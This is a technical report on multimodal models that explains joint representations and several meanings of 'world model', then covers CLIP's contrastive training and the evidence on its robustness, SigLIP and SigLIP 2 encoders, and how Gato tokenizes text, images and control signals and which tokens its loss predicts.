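# Multimodal general-purpose models: joint representations in CLIP, Gato and their successors, and what they imply for world models

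## What joint representations and world models are

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one modality, or kind of data, such as text, images, video, sound, or the control signals that move a robot or a game character. A joint representation is an internal code that such a network uses for inputs of different modalities, so that a photograph of a cup and the word "cup" become comparable or have the same effect on the network's output. A world model, in the sense most relevant here, predicts how a situation changes when someone acts on it. Researchers have often hoped that joint representations would lead to world models, so that a network trained on words, pictures and movements together would capture how things behave and not just which words tend to go with which pictures.

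Whether that hope holds up depends on what "joint representation" and "world model" mean. Both terms are hard to define, but an example helps. A hand pushes a cup near the edge of a table, and the cup falls. A sentence, a photograph, a video clip or the log of a robot arm's motor commands can record that event.

### Turning data into vectors

Neural networks compute with numbers, so the first step is to split the data into a sequence of units, called tokens, and code them as numbers. The sentence "the cup fell" might give three tokens, one per word, and a photograph gives a grid of patches with one token each. The network then represents each token by an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a seminar textbook by Matthias Aßenmacher's students at LMU Munich, also covers an older scheme, one-hot coding, which gives every word a vector with a single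 non-zero entry. One-hot vectors put "cup" as far from "mug" as from "Thursday", whereas trained embeddings put words of similar meaning close together.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0.

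A transformer is a network that passes a sequence of embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. In "the cup broke when it hit the floor", attention can carry information from "cup" into the vector for "it". Attention is not specific to language, so the same architecture can process image patches or motor commands once they have been converted to vectors.

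Training usually has two stages. Pretraining uses a large, general collection of data and a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting the next word in billions of sentences. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for one purpose, such as a few thousand photographs labelled "broken cup" or "intact cup". A network works zero-shot when it performs a task without training examples of that task. For example, it might sort the same photographs by measuring which phrase's representation is closer to that of each photograph.

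### Three ways to join modalities

One way to build a joint representation is to train two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a single embedding, so that their outputs share one space. An image encoder $f$ maps a photograph $x$ to $f(x)$, a text encoder $g$ maps a caption $y$ to $g(y)$, and contrastive training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. The two encoders are connected only through their outputs. The training objective measures whether the embedding of a photograph of a falling cup lies closest to that of its own caption, but it doesn't specify how each encoder computes its embedding.

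Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system, takes a different approach and puts everything into one sequence. Captions become word tokens, photographs become patches, a robot arm's commands become coded numbers, and one transformer learns to predict tokens from those that came before. Because all the modalities pass through the same weights, the same parts of the network can process several of them, but a large network also has room to process each modality in a separate part.

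Another approach starts with a pretrained language model. A vision encoder turns the photograph into vectors, a connecting module converts those vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model answers in text. Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind system covered in *Multimodal Deep Learning*, freezes the weights of its pretrained vision and language models and trains only the layers that link them. A system built this way can describe the falling cup fluently even if almost everything it encodes about falling came from text.

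### Three senses of "world model"

Authors may mean quite different things by "world model." According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), papers can report strong progress under one meaning of the term but remain incomparable under another.

The most precise meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. A world model there predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual formulation as three probability distributions:

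$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad p(o_t \mid s_t), \qquad p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

For the cup, the state $s_t$ includes its position, speed and weight, the action $a_t$ is the push, the observation $o_t$ is what a camera records, and the reward $r_t$ scores the outcome, say −1 for a broken cup. The essential part is the transition distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the push.

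In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a small world model for a car-racing game. They recorded 10,000 runs of a car that acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into a vector $z_t$ of 32 numbers. A second network, with a memory $h_t$ of earlier frames and actions, learned to predict the next compressed frame as a distribution $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. A controller with only 867 parameters then set the steering, acceleration and brake from $z_t$ and $h_t$. With both inputs, it averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 needed to solve the game. With $z_t$ alone, it averaged 632, and the car wobbled and ran off the track on sharper corners. The predictive memory therefore improved the driving considerably, although some of the gain may come from having a record of motion, which a single frame lacks. In a second game, VizDoom, they trained a controller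 entirely in a version of the game generated by the model, then transferred it to the real game.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design for machine intelligence centred on a world model of this type. Meta AI's summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), describes a world-model module that estimates what perception leaves out about the present state and predicts future states, including those that would follow from actions the agent is considering. The module need not predict everything, because decisions usually depend on a few relevant details, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) argue in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. For example, an agent may need to predict whether a cup will fall, but not how light will glint off its glaze.

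The job of estimating what perception leaves out is harder than it sounds. One image can correspond to different velocities, contacts and masses, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, so a photograph of the cup at the table's edge fits a cup at rest and a cup already sliding, a full one and an empty one. A world model has to carry such alternatives along and revise them. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, write the revision as Bayesian filtering, with $b_t$ for the belief at time $t$, $T$ for the transition model and $O$ for the observation model:

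$$b_t(s_t) \propto O(o_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t-1}} T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s_{t-1})$$

The update applies the transition model to the old belief, then reweights the result using the new observation. Suppose a cup is opaque and equally likely to be full or empty, and a light push sends an empty cup over the edge with probability 0.9 and a full one with probability 0.1. If the cup falls, the belief that it was empty rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

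Researchers who study the insides of trained networks use "world model" differently, to mean an internal representation of the state of some domain. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this sense precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its internal activations onto a simplified description of the world behind the input. For the cup, that description could be "standing", "tipping" or "falling". Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the description straight from the input, *emergent* if none could read it from the output, and *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. These criteria do not require the network to simulate the results of actions, and the predictive network in Ha and Schmidhuber's paper does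 not necessarily meet them.

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on transcripts of the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. The transcripts used one token for each of the 60 squares on which players place discs, and the model was given no information about the rules or the board. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Small two-layer probes could identify the contents of the squares from its activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, against about 26% on an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. Linear probes had error rates above 20% when the discs were labelled "black" and "white", but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg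 (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code by labelling them "mine" and "yours". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite evidence that the same network also relies on brittle heuristics, so the board representation explains only part of its play.

In product announcements, "world model" mostly means a generator of explorable video. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that turns a text prompt into a scene a user can move through in real time, at 24 frames per second. The network generates each frame from the description, the preceding frames and the user's actions. Google announced a successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026, with sound, speech and, by Google's account, more accurate collisions. Its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is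 Genie 4, Google's new world model*. Google opened the system to subscribers on 18 November with about one minute of continuous use, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026), and complex physical interactions remained a research problem.

Genie overlaps with the predictive sense because it responds to a user's actions. But its output is pixels, and a falling cup can look convincing while moving at the wrong speed and landing in the wrong place. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its main title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, separates predictive world models from generative world simulators on similar grounds. The Shanghai team adopt a finer division from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li: renderers output images, simulators track how states change, and planners choose actions. They do not count every large video generator as a world model in the strict, decision-centred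 sense.

In the rest of this report, "world model" without a qualifier means a model that predicts how a state changes, usually given an action. This is close to the Shanghai team's proposal, which reserves the term for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model its transitions (under intervention, where relevant) and generate testable predictions. The team formally defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources, and adds that it must handle all perceptual modalities. This report leaves out that last requirement because it would exclude Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model, which uses only images and controls, and would settle by definition whether a world model needs several modalities.

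### Five claims that evidence can test

People who say a multimodal model "understands" the falling cup may mean any of several things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

1. The model pairs items across modalities. Given a photograph of the cup in mid-air, it must score "a cup falls off a table" above "a cup stands on a table". A network could manage this on a cue as thin as motion blur.

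2. The modalities share a structure. Relations among the images must resemble relations among the sentences: if the picture of the falling cup lies nearer to one of a falling plate than to one of a bookshelf, the captions should show the same pattern. Since the claim concerns patterns of distance, it can hold for two networks that researchers trained separately and whose vectors have no common coordinates.

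3. The network uses one internal representation for both. Some part of it must encode "falling" whether the input is the photograph or the sentence, and the output must depend on that part. A successful probe does not establish this, because information can sit in activations that later layers ignore. A better test alters the representation and checks whether the network's answers about the photograph and about the sentence both change.

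4. Training on one modality improves performance in the other. Here the comparison is between networks. Researchers might train one on text alone and another on the same text plus videos of falling objects, then give both written questions about cups. The network with the videos must do better, and by more than additional training alone would explain. It could also do worse, if the two kinds of data compete for the network's capacity.

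5. The model predicts the effects of actions. Given the cup's state and a push, it must predict whether the cup falls, and the prediction must change correctly when the push is weaker, when it points away from the edge, or when the cup is full. If most clips of a cup at a table's edge end in a fall, a network can do well on such footage by predicting a fall every time. Varying the push exposes the shortcut.

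The claims become more demanding down the list, but a later one can be true when an earlier one is false. Two networks can share a structure even if they were trained separately. Ha and Schmidhuber's model predicts the effects of steering in its racing game without using any text. Babies, too, learn at around nine months that unsupported objects fall, as Meta AI notes in presenting LeCun's proposal, long before they can say so.

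## How CLIP puts images and text in one space

Before 2021, most image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories, usually the 1,000 classes into which people had sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. A network trained on ImageNet could label a photograph "coffee mug", but it needed new labelled photographs to learn to tell broken mugs from intact ones. Text on the web names far more things than ImageNet does, and much of it already appears beside a picture. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used that text as the training signal for CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training).

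Others had tried this before, on one or two hundred thousand images. CLIP is a simplified version of one such system, ConVIRT, a model for medical images, and differs from it mainly in scale.

### Collecting the pairs

The captioned collections of the time were small or messy. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which crowd workers had labelled, held about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M held 100 million photographs from Flickr, but many of their titles were file names, and only 15 million had a title or description in ordinary English.

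The OpenAI team therefore gathered its own image-text pairs from public web sources, searching for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The team added word pairs that tend to occur together, the titles of frequently searched articles, and entries from WordNet, a lexical database. It limited each query to 20,000 pairs to keep the most common subjects from dominating the dataset. The search produced 400 million pairs.

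### From a batch to a loss

Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder $f$ turns each image $x_i$ into a feature vector. OpenAI tried both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, which treat image patches as tokens. The best model was a Vision Transformer that cut each 336×336-pixel image into 576 patches. The text encoder $g$ is also a transformer. It takes at most 76 tokens and uses the vector at the end-of-text marker to represent the whole text.

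The two encoders' feature vectors can differ in size, so each encoder has a learned matrix, $W_I$ or $W_T$, that projects its features to a common number of dimensions. Dividing by the norm then gives every vector a length of 1:

$$u_i = \frac{W_I f(x_i)}{\|W_I f(x_i)\|}, \qquad v_j = \frac{W_T\, g(y_j)}{\|W_T\, g(y_j)\|}$$

The dot product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is now the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. These similarities form an $N \times N$ table, with the $N$ true pairs on the diagonal and the $N^2 - N$ mismatches elsewhere. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries.

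The loss treats every row and every column of the table as a multiple-choice question:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of the right caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$ among all the images. The loss is a symmetric cross-entropy, which falls as both probabilities approach 1. It uses no fixed list of classes, because the alternatives to the right caption are the other captions in the batch.

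The number $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how much a given difference in similarity counts. Take a batch of two pairs, a falling cup with its caption and a bookshelf with its caption. Suppose that both matched pairs have a cosine of 0.30 and both mismatched pairs a cosine of 0.20. The probability of the right caption is then

$$\frac{e^{0.30/\tau}}{e^{0.30/\tau}+e^{0.20/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.10/\tau}}$$

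With $\tau = 0.07$ this is about 0.81, and the loss is 0.21. With $\tau = 0.01$ it is 0.99995, and the loss is almost zero. A low temperature also penalizes errors more heavily. If the two cosines were swapped, the loss would be 1.6 at a temperature of 0.07 and 10 at 0.01.

CLIP learns the temperature along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below the equivalent of 0.01, because training otherwise became unstable. A low temperature is useful partly because the batch is so large. If all 32,767 wrong captions had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the image and the right one had 0.30, the right caption would get a probability of about 0.0001 at the starting temperature and 0.40 at the minimum.

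This loss depends only on differences between similarities. Subtracting 0.1 from every cosine in the table would leave the loss unchanged, so a photograph and its caption need not end up very near each other. In practice, images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, a separation known as the modality gap.

### Why matching beat captioning

OpenAI first trained an image network and a text transformer together to predict each image's caption word by word. The transformer had 63 million parameters and already used twice as much computing power as the image encoder. This model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline, which predicted only a bag of words, meaning the words in the caption regardless of their order. When OpenAI kept the bag-of-words encoding but replaced prediction with the contrastive objective, the model learned another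 four times faster.

Captions are hard to predict from images because they vary so much. A photograph of a cup might come with "my favourite mug", "Sunday morning" or the name of a shop, and a captioning network is trained to predict which. A contrastive network only has to match each photograph with the caption that fits it better than it fits the others. The drawback is that CLIP can only rank texts it is given, not write new ones.

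These comparisons measured how fast a network learned to name the objects in ImageNet. Word order matters little for that task, so the results would barely reflect anything a captioning network learns from the difference between "the cup on the book" and "the book on the cup". The efficiency figures support contrastive training as a way to learn categories, which is only part of visual understanding.

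Even the efficient method required a lot of computation. OpenAI went through the 400 million pairs 32 times, and the largest Vision Transformer trained for 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

### Class names as a classifier

CLIP can classify photographs without labelled examples of the classes by treating the class names as candidate captions. The text encoder embeds a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a cup.", and the image encoder embeds the photograph. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding, divides by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, as in training. This amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled examples, so building a classifier for new classes requires only a new list of names.

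CLIP's accuracy depends on how the class names are worded. A bare name can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a breed of dog. Bare names are also unlike the training text, which was usually a full sentence. Putting each name into "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5.

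"Zero-shot" had usually meant recognising categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues used it to mean testing CLIP on datasets it had not trained on, so a category could appear thousands of times among the 400 million training pairs and the test would still count as zero-shot. Much of the later dispute stems from this difference in definition.

### The first results

Zero-shot CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. It matched the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. The best earlier zero-shot attempt, from 2017, reached 11.5%, though with far less data and computing power.

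The team tested CLIP on over 30 datasets. On 27 of them, they compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier that used ResNet-50's features and all the available labels, and CLIP did better on 16. It did especially well at recognising actions in video, perhaps because web text contains many verbs while ImageNet's labels are nouns. It did worse than the classifier by more than 10 points at identifying flower species and aircraft variants.

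CLIP was weak at classifying satellite photographs, detecting tumours in tissue and counting objects in synthetic scenes. Its performance could be close to chance when judging the distance to the nearest car. Someone would need counts and distances to work out whether a pushed cup will go over the edge, so errors in these matter more for world models than confusing two kinds of aircraft.

CLIP could recognise digitally rendered text, yet it scored a surprisingly low 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a simple classifier of raw pixels does better. A search of the training data found almost no similar images. The paper concludes that CLIP does little about the brittleness of deep learning, and that the approach depends on the hope that a large and varied enough training set will cover everything.

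CLIP nonetheless looked unusually robust to changes in the type of image. Researchers had assembled seven test sets that share classes with ImageNet but contain different kinds of images, such as sketches, artworks, video frames and objects seen from odd viewpoints. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on the seven sets.

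The paper left open whether the robustness came from language, from the size and variety of the data, or from something else.

### Language or coverage?

To separate these explanations, researchers need a measure of robustness that does not simply reward better models. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used effective robustness. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that gives the accuracy on a shifted test set that one would expect from a model's ImageNet accuracy, and measured how far a new model $f$ lies above it:

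$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

On ImageNetV2, a second test set collected using ImageNet's original procedure, most ImageNet models lose 12 points of accuracy and CLIP loses 6, so CLIP's effective robustness there is roughly 6 points.

The team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's images, then trained one network contrastively on the text and another on the class labels, using the same images. If language made networks robust, the first should have been more robust than the second. Instead, both had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. The networks trained on text were weak, reaching only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet with the best captions. Seeing too little language probably doesn't explain their lack of robustness, because starting from OpenAI's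 trained text encoder raised accuracy without adding effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using 15 million Flickr images with captions. They took an encoder trained on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with labels obtained by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar. The robustness came from the variety of the images. Language helped indirectly, because captions let a team use hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody could have labelled by hand. This is evidence against treating CLIP's robustness as a benefit of joining two modalities.

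Varied training images might help CLIP by teaching it more general features, or simply by including near-duplicates of the test images. Near-duplicates explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used LAION, an open collection of web images and captions, because OpenAI's data is proprietary. They removed 8.3 million images that resembled a test set of sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet does, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have scored about 14%.

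Later work by some of the same researchers weakened this defence of CLIP. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier, pruned training set were renditions such as sketches and paintings. Removing the close matches for a sketch of a dog, for example, still leaves sketches of cats, cartoons and paintings in the data. The researchers used a classifier to build a set of 57 million natural photographs without renditions, and trained CLIP on those alone. It did markedly worse on renditions, which indicates that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize from photographs to drawings came from training on drawings.

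*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes experiments that varied the mix of visual styles in the training data while holding the model, the training process and the distribution of classes constant. More styles improved generalisation. But including some classes in a given style did not always help CLIP recognise other classes in that style, so a network trained on many sketches can still fail on sketches of other classes.

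A parallel argument concerns concepts instead of styles. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets occurred in the training data of 34 models, 10 of them CLIP models and the rest image generators. For the CLIP models, a concept counted when it appeared in both an image and its caption. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of that count:

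$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log(\text{number of training examples})$$

If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, adding another ten takes 10,000 examples. The pattern held after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained on purely synthetic data. The team then collected test photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

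The title's "exponential" fairly describes the curve. It is less certain that rarity explains why models fail on rare concepts, because those concepts also tend to be harder to recognise. A wormsnake is easier to confuse with similar animals than a dog is, however many photographs of it there are. Comparing concepts cannot fully separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy across ImageNet's classes depended less on class frequency than that of ordinary supervised networks. They attribute part of the difference to the number of classes each model compares at each training step. A supervised network compares every image with all 1,000 classes, so the common classes always compete with the rare ones. A CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs from their captioned ImageNet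 data contained only about 600 classes, so many common classes were missing at any given step. Supervised networks became less biased toward common classes when the researchers limited them to a random subset of classes at each step.

The two findings are compatible. CLIP handles rare concepts better than a supervised classifier would on equally imbalanced data, but it still does much better on common concepts than on rare ones.

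### What an accuracy score can establish

A high zero-shot score is good evidence that a network matches images with texts, for the kinds of image and concept its training covered. It shows that the right phrase usually scored above the other phrases on the list, so the difficulty of the test depends on the list. Telling "a cup" from "a bookshelf" is easy, while telling "a cup about to fall" from "a cup standing safely" takes some grasp of position and support. Standard benchmarks mostly contain easy choices, and so do training batches. Few batches contain two captions that use the same words in different arrangements, so the loss puts little pressure on the encoders to record which colour goes with which object, and CLIP-type models often fail to do so.

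Radford and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses in their tests. They repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP, which would be impossible in a truly zero-shot setting. They also called their suite of 27 datasets somewhat haphazard and "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP". Leakage of test images into the training data was a smaller concern. They found a median overlap of 2.2% and estimated that it had inflated no score by more than 0.6 points.

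Low zero-shot scores also need careful interpretation. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on German traffic signs, but a linear probe on its features beat the best ImageNet model on the same task by 14.7 points. The image embeddings contained the information needed to classify the signs, but matching them to the class names didn't recover it.

None of these tests measures whether a network can predict what happens next.

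### SigLIP and the encoders in current models

CLIP's loss has a practical drawback. Each probability depends on a whole row or column of the table, so the processors sharing a batch need a view of all the similarities at once. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice questions with a separate yes-or-no question for every pair. The resulting model is SigLIP. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), which builds on it, gives a formula that comes to this in the notation used above:

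$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(a\, s_{ij} + b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. The learned scale $a$ corresponds to $1/\tau$, and the learned bias $b$ sets the threshold between a match and a mismatch. In the two-pair batch, a scale of 100 and a bias of −25 would give each matched pair a 0.993 probability of belonging together and each mismatched pair a 0.007 probability.

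SigLIP does better than CLIP's loss at small batch sizes and also allows very large ones. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs and found that the benefit of larger batches faded quickly, with about 32,000 pairs being enough. With a pretrained image encoder, they reached 84.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after two days on four of Google's TPU chips. SigLIP changed the compute needed for training more than it changed the geometry of the shared space, which still has a modality gap, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes.

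*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combined the pairwise objective with caption prediction. OpenAI had dropped caption prediction as too slow, although the CLIP paper suggested trying the two together. *SigLIP 2* also trained the image encoder to fill in masked parts of images and to match its own outputs (self-distillation), curated the data during training, and added more languages. The resulting models beat SigLIP at every model size in classification, in retrieval and when used inside vision-language models.

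That last use is now the most important. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image encoders for multimodal language models, and versions of SigLIP 2 take the top nine places. Higher resolution helps with some tasks much more than others. With the same language model, increasing one version's input from 224 to 384 pixels a side raised its score on questions about documents from 15.7 to 24.6, but its score on general questions about photographs rose only from 66.9 to 67.9. Robotics researchers use these encoders too. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares SigLIP and SigLIP 2 with other encoders for control policies.

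A language model with such an encoder usually receives a vector for each patch or small group of patches, through a connecting module, rather than CLIP's single vector per image. It uses what the encoder learned about images while training to rank captions by cosine similarity, but does not do that ranking itself.

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much a visual encoder helps a small language model use images. They compared a model that took raw pixel patches with the same model behind a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. They scored each model's predictions of the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The rise in loss from real to shuffled measures how much the model uses the arrangement of the image, including any writing in it. On document images, shuffling raised the loss by 0.70 nats (the unit of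 loss with natural logarithms) with the encoder and by 0.06 without it. For digits in answers about documents, access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, and by 2 to 3 percentage points without it.

Nearly all of the improvement in the model without an encoder came from predicting the language better. Its loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats during training, but swapping in the grey image never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats.

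SigLIP 2's advantage came from its training, not its architecture. A copy with random starting weights showed no such benefit when Ge and colleagues trained it for 8 billion tokens. But large models can learn to use the arrangement of an image without a separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B and two other public models that take pixel patches directly gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats from this arrangement on the same documents, close to the 0.65 to 0.82 of recent models with encoders. Making the small model larger did not help, so the likely reasons for the large models' gains are more image-text data, staged training and a pretrained language model.

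## How Gato turns text, images and control into one sequence

CLIP's two encoders can match a photograph with a caption, but they can't write a sentence or move a robot arm. Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, can do both. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

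### Coding each kind of data

Text is the simplest case. A standard tokenizer splits it into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 subwords, numbered from 0 to 31,999.

Gato splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them row by row from the top left. A small convolutional block turns the pixels of each patch directly into a vector, without using a numbered vocabulary of patches. These vectors join those of the other tokens in the sequence.

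Discrete values, such as button presses in a video game, become integers from 0 to 1,023. Some subwords of text use the same integers, so 3 may stand for a button press or a subword, and the network has to infer which from the surrounding tokens.

Continuous values are harder, because a robot's sensors can return numbers of very different sizes. Reed and colleagues first squeeze sensor readings with a mu-law formula, a logarithmic scaling that engineers have long used to compress sound:

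$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(\mu|x| + 1)}{\log(\mu M + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\quad M = 256$$

A reading of 256 becomes 1, a reading of 10 becomes 0.68 and a reading of 1 becomes 0.45. Readings between −1 and 1 therefore take up 45% of the scaled range, but less than half a percent of the raw range from −256 to 256. The scaling preserves small differences near zero, where a slight change in a joint's angle or speed may matter. Motor commands skip this step because they already lie between −1 and 1.

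The next step clips anything outside −1 to 1 and divides that range into 1,024 bins of equal width. A scaled value of 0.25 falls in bin

$$\left\lfloor 1024 \times \frac{0.25 + 1}{2} \right\rfloor = 640$$

Adding 32,000 gives token 32,640 and keeps the bin numbers from overlapping with the text vocabulary. A value of 0.25 is the command itself when it is for a motor, but represents a raw reading of about 0.116 when it comes from a sensor. When Gato outputs token 32,640 as a command, the software reverses the procedure and sends the motor a value near 0.25. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so rounding loses little precision.

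| Data | Coding | Token numbers | Target in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Subwords | 0 to 31,999 | Yes |
| Images | 16×16 patches, each turned into a vector | None | No |
| Discrete values | Integers | 0 to 1,023 | Only actions |
| Continuous values | Scaling if needed, then 1,024 bins | 32,000 to 33,023 | Only actions |

### How much fits in the context

A recording of a robot or a game becomes a series of timesteps. Each timestep starts with the observations, followed by a separator token and the action. If a timestep has $k$ text tokens, $m$ image patches, $n$ other observed values and $A$ action values, then $T$ timesteps take up

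$$L = T\,(k + m + n + 1 + A)$$

tokens. Gato trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which is very little for a robot. Suppose an arm supplies two camera images of 64 by 64 pixels and 12 joint readings, and takes 5 motor commands. The images make 32 patches, so each timestep needs 32 + 12 + 1 + 5 = 50 tokens, and the context holds 20 complete timesteps. At 20 commands a second, that is one second of experience.

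That second of input might show a cup sliding toward the edge of a table, but not who had put it there earlier or whether it had been filled. When running Gato, Reed and colleagues added a memory that carries over activations from earlier tokens, but they had not trained the network with it. On the real robot they shortened the context to a single timestep, which can include joint readings but not the earlier frames a network could use to estimate how a block is moving.

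### What the loss leaves out

Gato is trained to predict the next token, but only some of the tokens count. For one sequence the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{1024} m_l \,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

where $m_l$ is 1 if token $s_l$ is text or part of an action and 0 otherwise. In the 50-token timestep above, only the 5 motor commands count. Gato reads the other 45 tokens as context but never has to predict them.

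What the network learns from control data is thus a policy, a rule for choosing actions:

$$p(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A world model would predict $o_{t+1}$, or the underlying state, from the same history and the action $a_t$. If an expert pushes a cup gently because a hard push would knock it over, Gato is trained to push gently too. Its loss does not train it to predict the fall that a hard push would cause, and recordings of a good expert contain few such falls.

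Masking out sensor readings was a design choice, since they have token numbers and a team could train the same network to predict them by changing $m_l$. Predicting images would take more work, because image patches have no token numbers for Gato's output layer to select. Some later robot models do predict observations as well as actions.

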